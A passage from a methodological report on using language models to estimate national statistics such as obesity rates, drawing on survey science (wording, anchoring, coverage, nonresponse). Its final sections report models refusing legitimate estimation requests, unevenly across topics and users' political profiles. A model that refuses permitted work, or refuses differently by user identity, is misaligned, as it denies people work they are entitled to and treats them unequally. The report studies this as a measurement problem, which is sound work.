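The welfare gap was at least 38 points in all 15 surveys. In an earlier paper, *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, Smith argues that "welfare" also brings waste and bureaucracy to mind, so the two wordings measure partly different attitudes. The crime wording has another fault, since it asserts that crime is rising. Its lead over "law enforcement" shrank in the 1990s as crime fell, perhaps because more people noticed that the assertion was false.

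The effect of a word also depends on the question around it. When the polling company YouGov swapped "government welfare" for "government assistance" in questions about these programmes and the people who use them, it found no significant difference.

Questions that seem logically equivalent can get different answers. In 1941 Donald Rugg asked half of a sample whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. According to *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, 75% of the first half would not allow the speeches, but only 54% of the second half would forbid them. One explanation is that a ban sounds extreme, so people want stronger reasons before they agree to it.

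Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, report that 36 later replications in ten countries found the same asymmetry. They also repeated a comparison from a 1974 US survey, in which 65.8% of people would have let someone "speak" against religion and 71.7% would have allowed "the freedom to speak". They tested 23,370 people in 11 countries and found the effect in only five of the countries. They conclude that the effect depends on how much a country values freedom. A wording effect that the charity measures in one language model may likewise be absent from another.

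### Four steps in an answer

In *Background Papers* (Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues), the psychologist Roger Tourangeau divides answering a survey question into four steps: comprehension, retrieval, judgment and response. Errors can occur at each step. His example is a person asked about doctor visits in the past two weeks. The last column of the table applies the same steps to a model asked about obesity in Peru.

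| Step | Possible error about doctor visits | What the obesity prompt may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Counting this calendar week and the one before | Whether "obese" means a body mass index of 30 or more, and from what age people count as adults |
| Retrieval | Remembering two similar visits as one | Whether to use measured or self-reported weights, and from which year |
| Judgment | Placing an older visit within the two weeks | How to adjust an old or national figure to the year and group in question |
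| Response | Leaving out an embarrassing visit | Whether to give a percentage, a fraction or a number of people |

A language model may not work through these steps in order, or at all, but they make a useful checklist for a prompt. "How common is obesity among women in Peru?" leaves nearly everything in the last column unspecified. A better prompt would be "What percentage of women aged 18 and over in Peru had a body mass index of 30 or more in 2015, according to measured height and weight? Give the crude rate as a number from 0 to 100."

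The longer prompt removes the specification error but can't supply information the model lacks. If the model has learned only self-reported figures for Peru, it may still give one of those, which would be a measurement error.

*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to having models rate words, raises the same problem. A prompt that asks how familiar a word is should specify whether it means familiar to an adult native speaker, a child or a language learner. The guide suggests testing a more detailed prompt by checking whether its ratings correlate better with human ones. For the charity, that test would miss an important kind of bias, because a prompt that adds 3 points to every country's rate doesn't change the correlation with the true rates.

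### Paraphrases of numerical questions

Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, tested how paraphrasing a prompt affects rough numerical estimates in areas such as transport, personal finance and health. They wrote 24 question templates, filled each with 12 different sets of details, and produced ten paraphrases by translating the text through several languages and back into English. Five Llama and Gemma models gave about 1.77 million answers. Kunievsky and Evans then divided the variance in those answers among changes in the details, changes in the phrasing, and variation between repeated runs of the same prompt.

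Changes in the prompt's details, which should affect the answer, accounted for about half of the variance in the three larger models but only about 20% in the two smallest. The larger models were also more sensitive to phrasing. The small models seemed steadier across paraphrases partly because they responded less to every part of the prompt, and most of their variance was between runs. Stability across wordings therefore doesn't show that a model's estimates are useful, since a model that answered 25% for every country would be perfectly stable.

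Paraphrases can also push answers in the same direction. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten questions about values in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. They placed the answers on a two-dimensional map that researchers use to compare national cultures. On average, the friendly and combative tones both moved the models towards the more secular and self-expressive part of the map. The shifts ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 map units, and the largest was comparable to the distance between some countries. Answers about facts may be less sensitive to tone than answers about values, but the charity shouldn't assume that the errors from ten friendly paraphrases will cancel out.

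### An omitted instruction

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* attributes only 2.7% of the variance on the MMLU exam to the prompt, based on four wordings. Messing had also tried a fifth, which omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the replies to it broke off early. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share to 70%. If the other components had stayed the same, the prompt-related variance would have been more than 80 times as large.

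The fifth prompt changed the format of the models' answers without changing their knowledge of the exam subjects, but the scoring step would have counted the format change as a lack of knowledge. Messing excluded the prompt because of the format change, which is the right choice for measuring how much equivalent wordings matter. But anyone who used the fifth prompt in a real pipeline would get all of its errors, and a report based on the other four prompts would not show them.

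### Answer order and output format

Order effects matter to the charity if its prompt lists possible answers, such as "A. under 10%, B. 10 to 20%". Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, without describing any respondent, in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. The models tended to favour whichever answer was labelled "A".

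The researchers then averaged the results over different orders of the options. For models not trained to follow instructions, the adjusted answers were split almost evenly between the options, although people's answers to many of the questions are very uneven. Averaging removed the bias from option order, but the adjusted answers contained almost no information about the population.

Later models showed a different bias. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) describes software for giving questionnaires to language models and evaluates it on more than 40 million simulated answers. In one experiment, all nine models chose an option more often when it came last in the list. Llama-3.1-8B chose the same option over 20 times as often when it came last as when it came first. Because the direction of the bias differs between studies, the charity can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment,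 but it could reverse the list in half of its calls.

In one QSTN experiment, ten models played participants in a US election survey and rated their feelings towards various groups from 0 to 100. They received the 16 questions in separate calls, one after another in a conversation, or all in one message. For Llama-3.3-70B, the average error was between 17.7 and 18.2 points in all three formats. For Llama-3.2-1B, it was 30.2 points with all the questions together and 35.7 with separate calls.

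Sending everything in one message also used about a sixth as much input text as separate calls, so Kreutner and colleagues recommend it as a default, subject to testing. Their result may not carry over to a list of countries. One person's feelings towards 16 groups are related, but a model's answer for Peru's obesity rate should have less influence on its answer for Chile's.

About 32 million of the QSTN answers come from experiments by Ahnert and colleagues, who compared eight ways of getting a model to choose an option. They presented the options as full text or with labels such as letters, in the original or reversed order, and measured how well the answers agreed across these versions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, the largest models scored 0.74 when they had to write out one of the permitted answers, but 0.27 when the researchers read the answer from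 the probabilities of the first token. The output format can therefore make a pipeline more or less vulnerable to other changes in the prompt.

### Numbers in the prompt

*Anchoring* is the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number that the person or model has just seen, even an irrelevant one. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) tested several ways to reduce anchoring in language models. Reasoning before answering helped most, but no method removed the effect.

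Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, measured anchoring on 50 factual quantities. Before each estimate, the model saw a number that supposedly came from an unrelated random-number generator. The number was either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. Jhang compared the two resulting estimates with an index:

anchoring index = (ln high estimate − ln low estimate) ÷ (ln high anchor − ln low anchor)

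Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, and the high estimate is the model's estimate after the high anchor. An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and 1 means that the estimates moved in full proportion to them. The table converts the results for two models into obesity rates, assuming that each model would have answered 30% without an anchor and that anchors of 20% and 45% moved its answer by equal proportions.

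| Model and request | Anchoring index | Answers after the low and high anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one estimate | 0.95 | 20% and 44% |
| Qwen3-8B, five weighted estimates | 0.34 | 26% and 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b, one estimate | 0.04 | 29.5% and 30.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, five weighted estimates | 0.20 | 28% and 32% |

Asking for five estimates greatly reduced anchoring in one model and increased it in the other. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small anchoring indices when they gave a single estimate. However, a model that can recall the answer need not rely on an anchor, and an initial check suggested that GPT-6.1 Sol could recall many of the answers. Its result is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a poorly documented country. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Owusu and Feldman in which even accurate models remained susceptible to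 anchors when their confidence was low.

The charity could create an anchor by accident. If its formatting instruction is "reply with a number only, for example 25", all 7,600 questions will contain 25, and any pull towards that number would raise the estimates for countries with low rates and lower them for countries with high ones. The safest formatting example is probably one without a real number. Related figures can help, however, as Lorenz and Fritz's models became much more accurate when they could see other agents' results.

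### Scales and extra requests

Jhang also had models solve probability problems with known answers and reply on scales with different upper limits. A reply of 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 7, for instance, counted as 50%. With smaller scales, the models copied fewer of the percentages that appeared in the problem, but their errors grew.

Asking for whole numbers on a coarse scale also adds error. On a scale from 0 to 7, neighbouring answers are about 14 percentage points apart. In a pilot with only six problems, GPT-4o-mini's average error rose from 6.1 to 14.1 points when the prompt required five different whole numbers instead of one. Five different numbers out of a possible eight must be spread out, however confident the model is in one answer.

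Asking a model for extra information can change its estimate. In a larger experiment, Jhang had models give five estimates, either with or without a weight for each. Requesting weights raised the average error by 2.8 points on one set of problems and by 2.1 on another. Averaging the same five estimates with or without the weights gave nearly the same error. If the charity adds a request for weights or confidence scores, it should test whether the obesity rates change, even if it plans to ignore the extra numbers.

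### Unit mistakes

A model asked "what share of women" may answer 0.27, while one asked "what percentage" is more likely to answer 27. If 0.27 stands for 27% but the extraction program records it as 0.27%, the wording has led to a processing error. If the model used the wrong unit and its estimate is 0.27%, that is a measurement error. The full reply often shows which error occurred, so the charity should keep it along with the extracted number.

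If one of 30 replies is 0.27 instead of 27, an average of 27% falls by about 0.9 points. If one of the charity's two wordings produces fractions every time, the average falls to 13.6%. Using the median would not help, because with half of the values near 27 and half near 0.27, the median is also about 13.6.

Automatically repairing answers can introduce new errors. A rule that multiplies every number below 1 by 100 would convert a proportion of 0.27 to 27%, but it would also turn a true rate of 0.8% into 80%. Asking for "a percentage from 0 to 100, with a percent sign" removes most of the ambiguity beforehand.

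### Do two prompts ask the same question?

Two prompts ask different questions if a statistician with complete and accurate records for every country would have to answer them with different figures. By this test, crude and age-standardised rates answer different questions, and so do measured and self-reported rates. Asking for the percentage of women who are *not* obese also changes the question, but the charity can convert the answer by subtracting it from 100.

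The prompts should then match in everything that could affect the form of the reply. Messing requires them to have the same task, answer format, level of reasoning, inserted content and scoring method. For the charity, the answer format includes the unit, and the inserted content includes any example numbers.

Prompts that pass both checks can still produce different answers, so the charity also needs to compare them on real calls. Kunievsky and Evans allow for a tolerance, so prompts with the same meaning should produce close but not necessarily identical answers. The charity might accept an average difference of up to 1 point. Suppose it runs two prompts on 40 randomly chosen countries. The second gives rates averaging 3 points higher, and the differences have a standard deviation of 4 points across countries. The 95% interval for the average difference runs from about 2 to 4 points, which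 is above the 1-point limit, so the prompts are not interchangeable.

If the average difference were only 0.2 points, the interval would run from about −1 to 1.4, which is too wide to rule out a difference of more than 1 point. With all 190 countries, the same average and spread would give an interval from about −0.4 to 0.8, which is within the tolerance. The standard deviation of 4 points would still matter to a reader who wanted one country's figure.

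If two prompts differ in several ways, the charity can find which difference changes the estimate by varying one feature at a time. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) did this for prompts that differed in wording and layout by combining each wording with each layout. It also added two other formal versions to check that the effect of formality did not depend on one phrasing.

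Two prompts with different meanings can produce similar answers. For example, a model might give 27% for both measured and self-reported obesity because it fails to distinguish them. Kunievsky and Evans therefore also require that prompts with different meanings produce different answers. As a check, the charity could ask for the overweight rate, which includes everyone who is obese, so it must be higher.

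If two prompts give different estimates because one describes the wrong quantity, the charity should drop that prompt. If both describe the right quantity and the estimates still differ, the charity can average them until it has some true rates to check them against.

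## Which quantities are missing or poorly known?

Even a perfect prompt can't produce a figure for a country missing from the charity's list, which is a failure of frame coverage. It also does little to fix a knowledge gap, where a country's obesity rate rarely appears in the models' training data. Both problems tend to affect small and poor places most, so the errors are unlikely to cancel out in an average. Tests of web search as a remedy for knowledge gaps have had mixed results.

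### What a list can leave out

"Every country" can mean several things. *wdiexplorer* (2025), which describes software for exploring World Bank data, counts 189 member countries and 28 other territories with more than 30,000 people. If the charity used only the members, it would omit Cuba, which isn't one. If it used all 217, it would have a separate row for Hong Kong and might count people there twice if its figure for China already included them. The World Bank's data files also contain rows for groups such as "Low income" and "World", which a badly written program could treat as countries.

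A list built from available data can leave out the places with the poorest records. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tested models on local knowledge about US counties. For the questions based on official statistics, the researchers used only counties with complete data on 34 indicators. Of more than 3,100 counties, 681 qualified, and they sampled 180 of those. This was reasonable because a test needs correct answers, but models may do worse on the counties that didn't qualify. The charity would have the same problem if it listed only countries with a recent obesity survey.

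The charity could also ask a model to write the list. This would probably work for countries, since thousands of web pages list them, but would be riskier for less familiar sets, such as the health districts of Peru. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models on 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items, mostly about sport, entertainment, politics and films. It scored each list by F1, which combines the share of the model's items that are correct with the share of the correct items that the model found. If a model names eight items, six of them correct, and the full list has ten, those shares are 75% and 60%, and F1 is 67%.

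Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 did best, averaging 36.5%. Extended reasoning improved the lists, but even then only Gemini 3.1 Pro scored above 50% on questions that also asked for details about each item. The models did worst on African and Asian topics, although 78% of the questions were about the United States. Most questions combine several conditions, such as an award, a range of years and a result, so they are much harder than naming the world's countries.

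Comparing two lists gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Suppose a model lists 80 weight-loss clinics in Lima, a business directory lists 60, and 48 clinics appear on both. The model found 48 of the directory's 60 clinics, or 80%. If it found 80% of all the clinics in Lima, then Lima has about 100. Statisticians use the same method to estimate how many people a census missed.

The calculation assumes that a clinic on one list is no more likely than any other clinic to be on the second list. Two lists from language models would probably break this assumption, because both would tend to include the best-known clinics. The lists would then overlap too much, and the estimated total would be too low.

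### How much a missing country matters

The effect on an average depends on how many countries are missing and how much they differ from the rest:

bias of the covered mean = missing share × (covered mean − missing mean)

Suppose the charity's list omits 20% of countries, and the average obesity rate is 30% in the listed countries and 45% in the missing ones. The true average is 33%, so the list's average has a bias of 0.2 × (30 − 45) = −3 points.

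The charity could set limits on the average for the missing countries without knowing it exactly. If it is confident that this average lies between 5% and 65%, the bias in this example must be between +5 and −7 points. If only Kosovo is missing from a list of 190, the same limits on its rate keep the bias below 0.2 points in either direction.

The missing share has to be weighted the same way as the average. The 28 extra territories make up 13% of the World Bank's list but have around 1% of the world's people. If their obesity rates were 15 percentage points higher than elsewhere, leaving them out would lower an average that counts each place equally by about 1.9 points, but would lower an average weighted by population by less than 0.2 points.

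Even poor estimates for missing countries can make an overall average more accurate. Suppose the charity adds the missing 20% of countries, and the models' estimates for them average 35% when the true average is 45%. The overall average is now 31%, which is 2 points too low instead of 3. Adding the estimates would make the overall average less accurate only if their own average was wrong by more than 15 points. But a reader who looks up one of those countries would see a figure that is on average 10 points too low, with nothing in the table to show that it is less reliable than the others.

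### Where models know least

In *WorldBench*, Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024) asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics, including population and unemployment, in about 200 countries. They calculated relative error by dividing the difference between the model's answer and the true value by the larger of the two. The average relative error was 0.35 for high-income countries and 0.48 for low-income ones. If the true obesity rate is 30%, a relative error of 0.35 means an answer of about 20% or 46%, and 0.48 means about 16% or 58%. The 15 countries with the smallest errors were all high-income, and the 15 with the largest were all low-income.

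Those models are long out of date, but *NaijaFacts* found a similar gap in 2026. It tested eight models on the same 100 questions about population and health statistics for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. In English, the models averaged 20% correct for Nigeria and 49 to 50% for the other two countries. The three strongest, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, scored 28 to 29% for Nigeria and 66 to 79% for the others.

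Language was a smaller problem. Asking in Yorùbá instead of English lowered the average score for Nigeria by 9 points, and letting the models answer the Yorùbá questions in English recovered only about 2 of those points. Translating the charity's prompts into local languages therefore probably wouldn't help much.

The Nigerian score has two weaknesses as a guide to the charity's table. One survey report supplied 81 of the 100 answers, so a model that had learned little from that report would fail most of the test. The scoring also accepted only the correct figure or a close rounding of it. An answer of 28% would count as wrong if the true value was 30%, although the charity would be satisfied with an error that small.

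Models know little about Nigerian statistics. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) links factual recall to model size and how often a topic appears in the training data. However, frequency may not fully explain the gap, because the models tested in *NaijaFacts* did equally well on the United States and the United Kingdom, even though the United States has a much larger online presence. *NaijaFacts* suggests that format may matter too, because the Nigerian figures are mostly in tables inside PDF reports, while models learn mainly from ordinary prose.

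A country's wealth seems to matter more than its population. Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025), in *TiEBe*, tested nine models on news events from 22 countries. For events before 2023, average accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.73 with a country's total economic output but only 0.15 with its population. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the countries in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.)

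*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* found the same pattern with a quantity that is harder to look up. Four models estimated people's beliefs, in each of 125 countries, about what share of their compatriots would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. Errors were smaller in countries with higher national income and more internet use. But income explained only 11 to 27% of the variation in errors between countries, depending on the model, and internet use explained 8 to 24%. The charity could use income to decide which countries to check first, but not to predict the error for Eritrea.

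Missing facts may not fully explain why the models did worse in poor countries. When the researchers supplied a full set of national figures and then swapped the countries' names, the average error changed by less than 1 point. The models apparently relied on the figures, not on what they had learned about each country. If they still did worse in poor countries when given these figures, they may have been applying relationships that hold mainly in rich ones.

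A study of life satisfaction supports this explanation. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four models descriptions of 64,000 people in 64 countries and asked them to predict how satisfied each person was with life. Satisfaction rose steeply with income in the poorer countries, but the models predicted nearly the same rise everywhere.

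The models also understated differences between countries. With individual circumstances such as income and health held constant, countries' actual satisfaction differed from the United States level by between −2.1 and +1.0 points. Most of the differences the models predicted were within half a point of zero. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru were unusually satisfied, but the models predicted almost no difference from the United States or a negative one, even though the prompts named the country.

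This study predicted individual answers rather than national averages, and its models are old. Still, it suggests that a model with little information about a country may give a figure that would be typical elsewhere. For obesity, the estimates would then be too low in Pacific island countries, where rates are very high, and too high in countries such as Ethiopia, where rates are low.

### Knowledge that the answer leaves out

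Models can get rare statistics wrong even for rich countries. In *LocalBench*, the best model without web search came within 2% of the true value on only 12.8% of the numerical questions about US counties. But a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks useful information. *Revealing economic facts*, a Bank of England study by Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), found that models often contain information that isn't reflected in their written answers.

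The researchers studied US counties, regions of the European Union, districts in Germany and the United Kingdom, and companies listed on US stock markets. Their prompts were unfinished sentences, such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". They recorded the number the model wrote next and the model's *internal state* at the end of the prompt, a list of 4,096 numbers that the model computes as it processes the text.

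They then fitted a linear model, a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict the true statistic. They tested it only on counties in states left out of the fitting, so that it couldn't rely on what is typical of a state. The table shows the rank correlation between the true values and each method's estimates from Llama 3 8B, a small model whose internals anyone can inspect.

| Statistic | Places or firms | Written answer | Linear model |
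|---|---|---|---|
| Population | US counties | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Unemployment rate | US counties | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Mortgages at least 90 days overdue | US counties | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Businesses per 100,000 people | US counties | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Average house price | UK districts | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Government employees per 1,000 people | German districts | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Burglaries per 100,000 people | EU regions | −0.43 | 0.62 |
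| Total assets | US listed firms | 0.81 | 0.93 |

The written answers were about as good as the linear model for common statistics but much worse for rare ones, and for burglaries they ranked the regions partly in reverse order. With a larger language model, Llama 3 70B, the linear model was also better on average than the written answers. Letting a different model reason before answering did not consistently help, although it improved the estimates for the three county statistics on which the version without reasoning was worst.

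The linear model has an unfair advantage over the written answers because it learns from true values. It may also be working out the figure from general features of a county, such as how rural or poor it is, rather than extracting a figure the language model has stored. Buckmann and colleagues therefore tried a version that had no true values for the statistic in question and learned from true values for other statistics and the language model's own written answers. Its rank correlations were still 0.07 higher on average than those of the written answers, so the language model evidently held some useful information that its written answers did not convey.

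So a bad answer about Eritrea can have two causes. The model may have learned nothing relevant, in which case the charity needs another source. Or it may have learned something that its answer doesn't use. In that case, 50 true rates from other countries might be enough to extract it, since a linear model trained on 50 examples beat the written answers for nearly every statistic in the study. This requires access to the model's internal states, which the leading commercial providers don't give, so the charity would have to use a model with downloadable weights.

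The written answers gave the exact population of many counties, but for other statistics they clustered on a few values. People's answers cluster in a similar way when they round. Someone who weighs 73 kg may report 75, and surveys of weight usually find too many answers that end in 0 or 5.

Rounding alone adds little error. If a model had accurate estimates of every obesity rate and rounded them to the nearest 5%, its answers would be off by at most 2.5 percentage points, and typically by about 1.4. But a model that gives 25% for 60 different countries may be using 25% as a default where it has little information. The charity could tell the difference by checking the true rates for a few of those countries. They should all lie between 22.5% and 27.5% if the model is rounding, but could be anywhere from 5% to 50% if it is using a default.

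A default answer also makes the estimate look reliable, since the replies barely vary. They could vary least for some of the countries that the models have the least information about.

### Does web search fill the gap?

Models score much higher when they are given the page that contains the answer. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran repeated part of their test with the relevant Wikipedia pages supplied. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 34.6% to 84.7%, and that of Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model, rose from 16.0% to 80.5%. In a real search, though, the model would also have to find the page.

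In an encouraging early test, Moayeri and colleagues compared one model's performance with and without web retrieval. Retrieval cut its average error from 0.42 to 0.23, and the gap in error between the income groups with the largest and smallest errors fell from 0.15 to 0.02. The World Bank publishes all of the statistics tested online for nearly every country, so the model had a good chance of finding them.

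Hobor and colleagues had worse results in a preliminary trial, which used 25 questions from each of their four datasets and allowed up to five searches per question. Answers with search were better in only 39.8% of comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error grew by 140% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%. GPT-5.2's median error fell by about half, but on only 32 questions, so the improvement could be due to chance. The paper also reports the number of models inconsistently, giving six in the description of the method and four in the results.

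The researchers suggest that search disrupts models that already know the subject well. This may be true of Gemini 3 Pro, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the least accurate models in the main experiment. Another possible reason is that many questions had no published answer. The researchers calculated figures for narrow groups from raw data, so a search could find only figures for a different group or year. On the questions about obesity and other national health statistics, which do have published answers, search made little difference, winning 47% of the comparisons.

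Gao and colleagues also found that the effect of search depends on the model and the type of question. With search, GPT-4.1 came within 2% of the true value on 15.5% of the numerical questions about counties, up from 6.2% without it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 12.8%. On questions about local news and community life, search lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 47.0% to 35.6% and raised Gemini's from 52.5% to 56.8%.

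Retrieval doesn't always stop models from doing better on high-income regions. *MultiGlobeQA* (2026) tested nine models on geographical questions. When they retrieved facts from a structured database, four did better on high-income regions and five did better on low-income ones, with differences of up to 8.6 points in each direction.

None of these studies tested the agents of late 2026 on official statistics from poor countries, which is the evidence the charity needs most. Current agents can work on a task for hours, so they may be much better than a model limited to five searches at finding a table deep inside a health ministry's report. *NaijaFacts* recommends retrieval from official tables for this reason but did not test it.

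If the charity uses search, it should have the model record the page, year and definition behind every figure, and then check a sample. A reference in an answer is not enough, since Moayeri and colleagues found that the 650 answers mentioning the World Bank had an average error of 0.47, no better than the other answers. Search can also increase shared error if all three models find the same outdated web page.

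Nobody has measured the rate in some countries, so a search can't find a measured value. International tables still list a figure for these countries, which statisticians have estimated from other years and similar countries. An agent that finds such a figure has found another estimate, and the charity should label it as one.

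## What happens when the model does not answer?

A model with little information about obesity in Eritrea may guess a figure or give none. The harm from nonresponse depends more on which countries the calls fail for than on how many fail, and the right remedy depends on why they fail.

### Six kinds of non-answer

Survey organisations record a reason for every interview they fail to get. AAPOR's *Standard Definitions* (2023), a list of codes for this purpose, separates refusals from failures to make contact and from other causes, such as a language barrier. The charity can keep similar records for its calls to the model.

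| Why there is no number | Rough survey counterpart | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy refusal | A refusal | The model declines to compare ethnic groups by weight | Explain the purpose, or use another model |
| Statement of ignorance | A "don't know" | "I have no reliable data for Eritrea" | Find a source, or ask for a guess and label it |
| Request for clarification | A language problem | "Do you mean the crude rate?" | Correct the prompt for every country |
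| Exhausted output budget | A phone line that cuts out | An empty reply after long reasoning | Raise the limit and run the call again |
| Unreadable answer | Audio too poor to use | "Between a quarter and a third" | Fix the extraction program and reread the saved reply |
| Value discarded as implausible | An interview cancelled after a check | 270% | Look for a unit mistake in the full reply |

The wrong remedy can hide an error. Suppose that for 12 of 190 countries, a model returns a question about whether the charity wants the crude or the age-standardised rate. The prompt is just as ambiguous for the other 178, where the model returned one of the two without a question. Rerunning only the 12 failed calls with a clearer prompt would leave the specification error in the rest of the table. Discarding values is also risky, because a rule that removes every rate above 60% would catch some unit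 mistakes but also delete correct figures for some Pacific island countries.

Some non-answers are correct. If a model replies that South Sudan didn't exist in 2005, the charity should take that row off its list, just as a survey organisation leaves ineligible people out of its response rate.

AAPOR also separates the outcome of an attempt from what the organisation did next. "Maximum number of attempts" is not a reason for nonresponse, and neither is "retry limit reached" in a pipeline's log. If someone refuses and then stops answering the phone, the case remains a refusal. Likewise, a model's refusal followed by an empty reply should count as a refusal.

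The difference between refusing and not knowing can matter even within one model. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 infer the race of 19,998 North Carolina voters from their names. It refused for 20.9% of them and answered "Unknown" for 29.0%. Among Black voters, it tended to answer "Unknown" for older people and refuse for younger ones.

Researchers can also miscount refusals. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, searched replies for phrases such as "I can't". Their original program missed 20 refusals to prompts about North Koreans because those replies used a curly apostrophe. This error made one model appear to refuse these prompts 1.15 times as often as prompts about Americans, when the correct ratio was 1.76. They also counted very short texts as refusals, but made an exception for numerical ratings. The charity needs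 the same exception, since its ideal reply is "27".

### When 5% does more harm than 25%

The earlier formula for nonresponse bias, covariance divided by mean answering probability, also applies when a model gives no answer for some countries. Suppose the true average obesity rate is 25%. Model A gives no answer for 5% of countries, which have very high rates. Model B gives no answer for 25% of countries, but their rates are close to the average. All the answers the models give are correct.

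| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Countries without an answer | 5% | 25% |
| Their average obesity rate | 50% | 26% |
| Covariance | −1.25 | −0.25 |
| Mean answering probability | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Bias (points) | −1.3 | −0.3 |

Missing answers bias model A's estimate four times as much as model B's, although model A has only a fifth as many of them. The largest possible bias is still greater for model B, because it answers less often. Bethlehem's *Working with Response Probabilities* shows that the bias can't exceed the standard deviation of the quantity being estimated times √(1 ÷ mean answering probability − 1). If obesity rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the limit is 2.3 points for model A and 5.8 for model B.

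The charity can calculate this limit if it has a rough idea of the standard deviation, but it can't calculate the bias. Flygare and Hedlin point out in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias* that the covariance is hard to estimate because of the nonresponse itself.

Calls may also fail only some of the time. If the charity gets 30 replies for France and six for Tonga and averages them all, France counts five times as much as Tonga. Averaging each country's replies first avoids this, but it doesn't correct the figure for Tonga if all six replies came from one model that tends to give low figures.

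### Invalid answers in a test of eleven models

Hobor and colleagues report how often each model failed to give a usable answer to their 400 questions. The table shows the percentage of these invalid replies at each reasoning-effort setting.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 88.8 | 14.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 33.5 | 21.2 | 22.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 24.8 |
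| GPT-5-nano | 23.0 | 13.8 | 14.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.5 | – | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.8 | 12.0 | 13.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 (no reasoning) | 0.0 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-Chat (no reasoning) | 0.0 | – | – |

DeepSeek-Reasoner's 88.8% nonresponse rate was a technical failure. At low effort, it had 2,000 tokens (the short pieces of text a model produces) for its reasoning, and it usually ran out before writing an answer. With 16,000 tokens, it answered every question.

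Most of the other invalid replies were refusals to estimate or requests for clarification, which the study didn't count separately. The study also treated a reply as invalid if it lacked the requested estimate or either end of the requested range. A survey organisation might call such a reply a partial interview, and the charity could still use any estimate it contained.

Gemini 3 Pro had a median error of 15.9% at low reasoning effort and 20.9% at high effort, but at low effort it gave valid answers to only 314 of the 400 questions, and these tended to be the easier ones. The 15.9% is roughly the 157th smallest of its 314 errors. If it had got the other 86 questions badly wrong, its median over all 400 would have been about the 200th smallest error, which is larger. The published figures don't show how much of the 5-point gap this explains.

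A fair comparison of two methods scores them on the same questions. In the study of voters' names, Haiku labelled only about half of the voters and got 89.3% of those right. The program pyethnicity, which was trained on voter records, labelled everyone and got 78.5% right, but on the half that Haiku labelled, it got 90.0% right. When Pipal and colleagues excluded the names pyethnicity was least sure of, so that it too labelled half, its accuracy rose to 94.1%.

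With eleven models, the questions that all of them answered could be only the easiest ones. The charity should therefore also score each model on the full list, substituting a value such as the regional average wherever the model gave no answer.

### Which topics and groups do refusals fall on?

Leading models now rarely refuse ordinary medical questions. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-5.4 declined 0.06% of open-ended medical questions across nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash declined none. The older GPT-4o declined 0.44% overall, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. Models should therefore refuse few of the charity's obesity questions on policy grounds.

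Models might refuse more often when asked to estimate abortion rates. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that refusals by two Llama models were concentrated on Gaza, Indigenous rights, abortion and Ukraine, and were rare on climate, healthcare and gun control. Refusals also varied with the user's biography. On Gaza, Llama 3.1 8B refused conservative users 64.9% of the time and liberal users 16.2% of the time. Nguyen and Ahmad tried 30 versions of their prompt, and the same model refused every time to say whether abortion and homosexuality are justifiable, so more wordings would probably not have produced an answer.

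People avoid some of the same subjects that language models do. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), the two questions that survey participants skipped most were about their position on the left-right scale and whether women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. For each of these questions, at least one language model refused completely.

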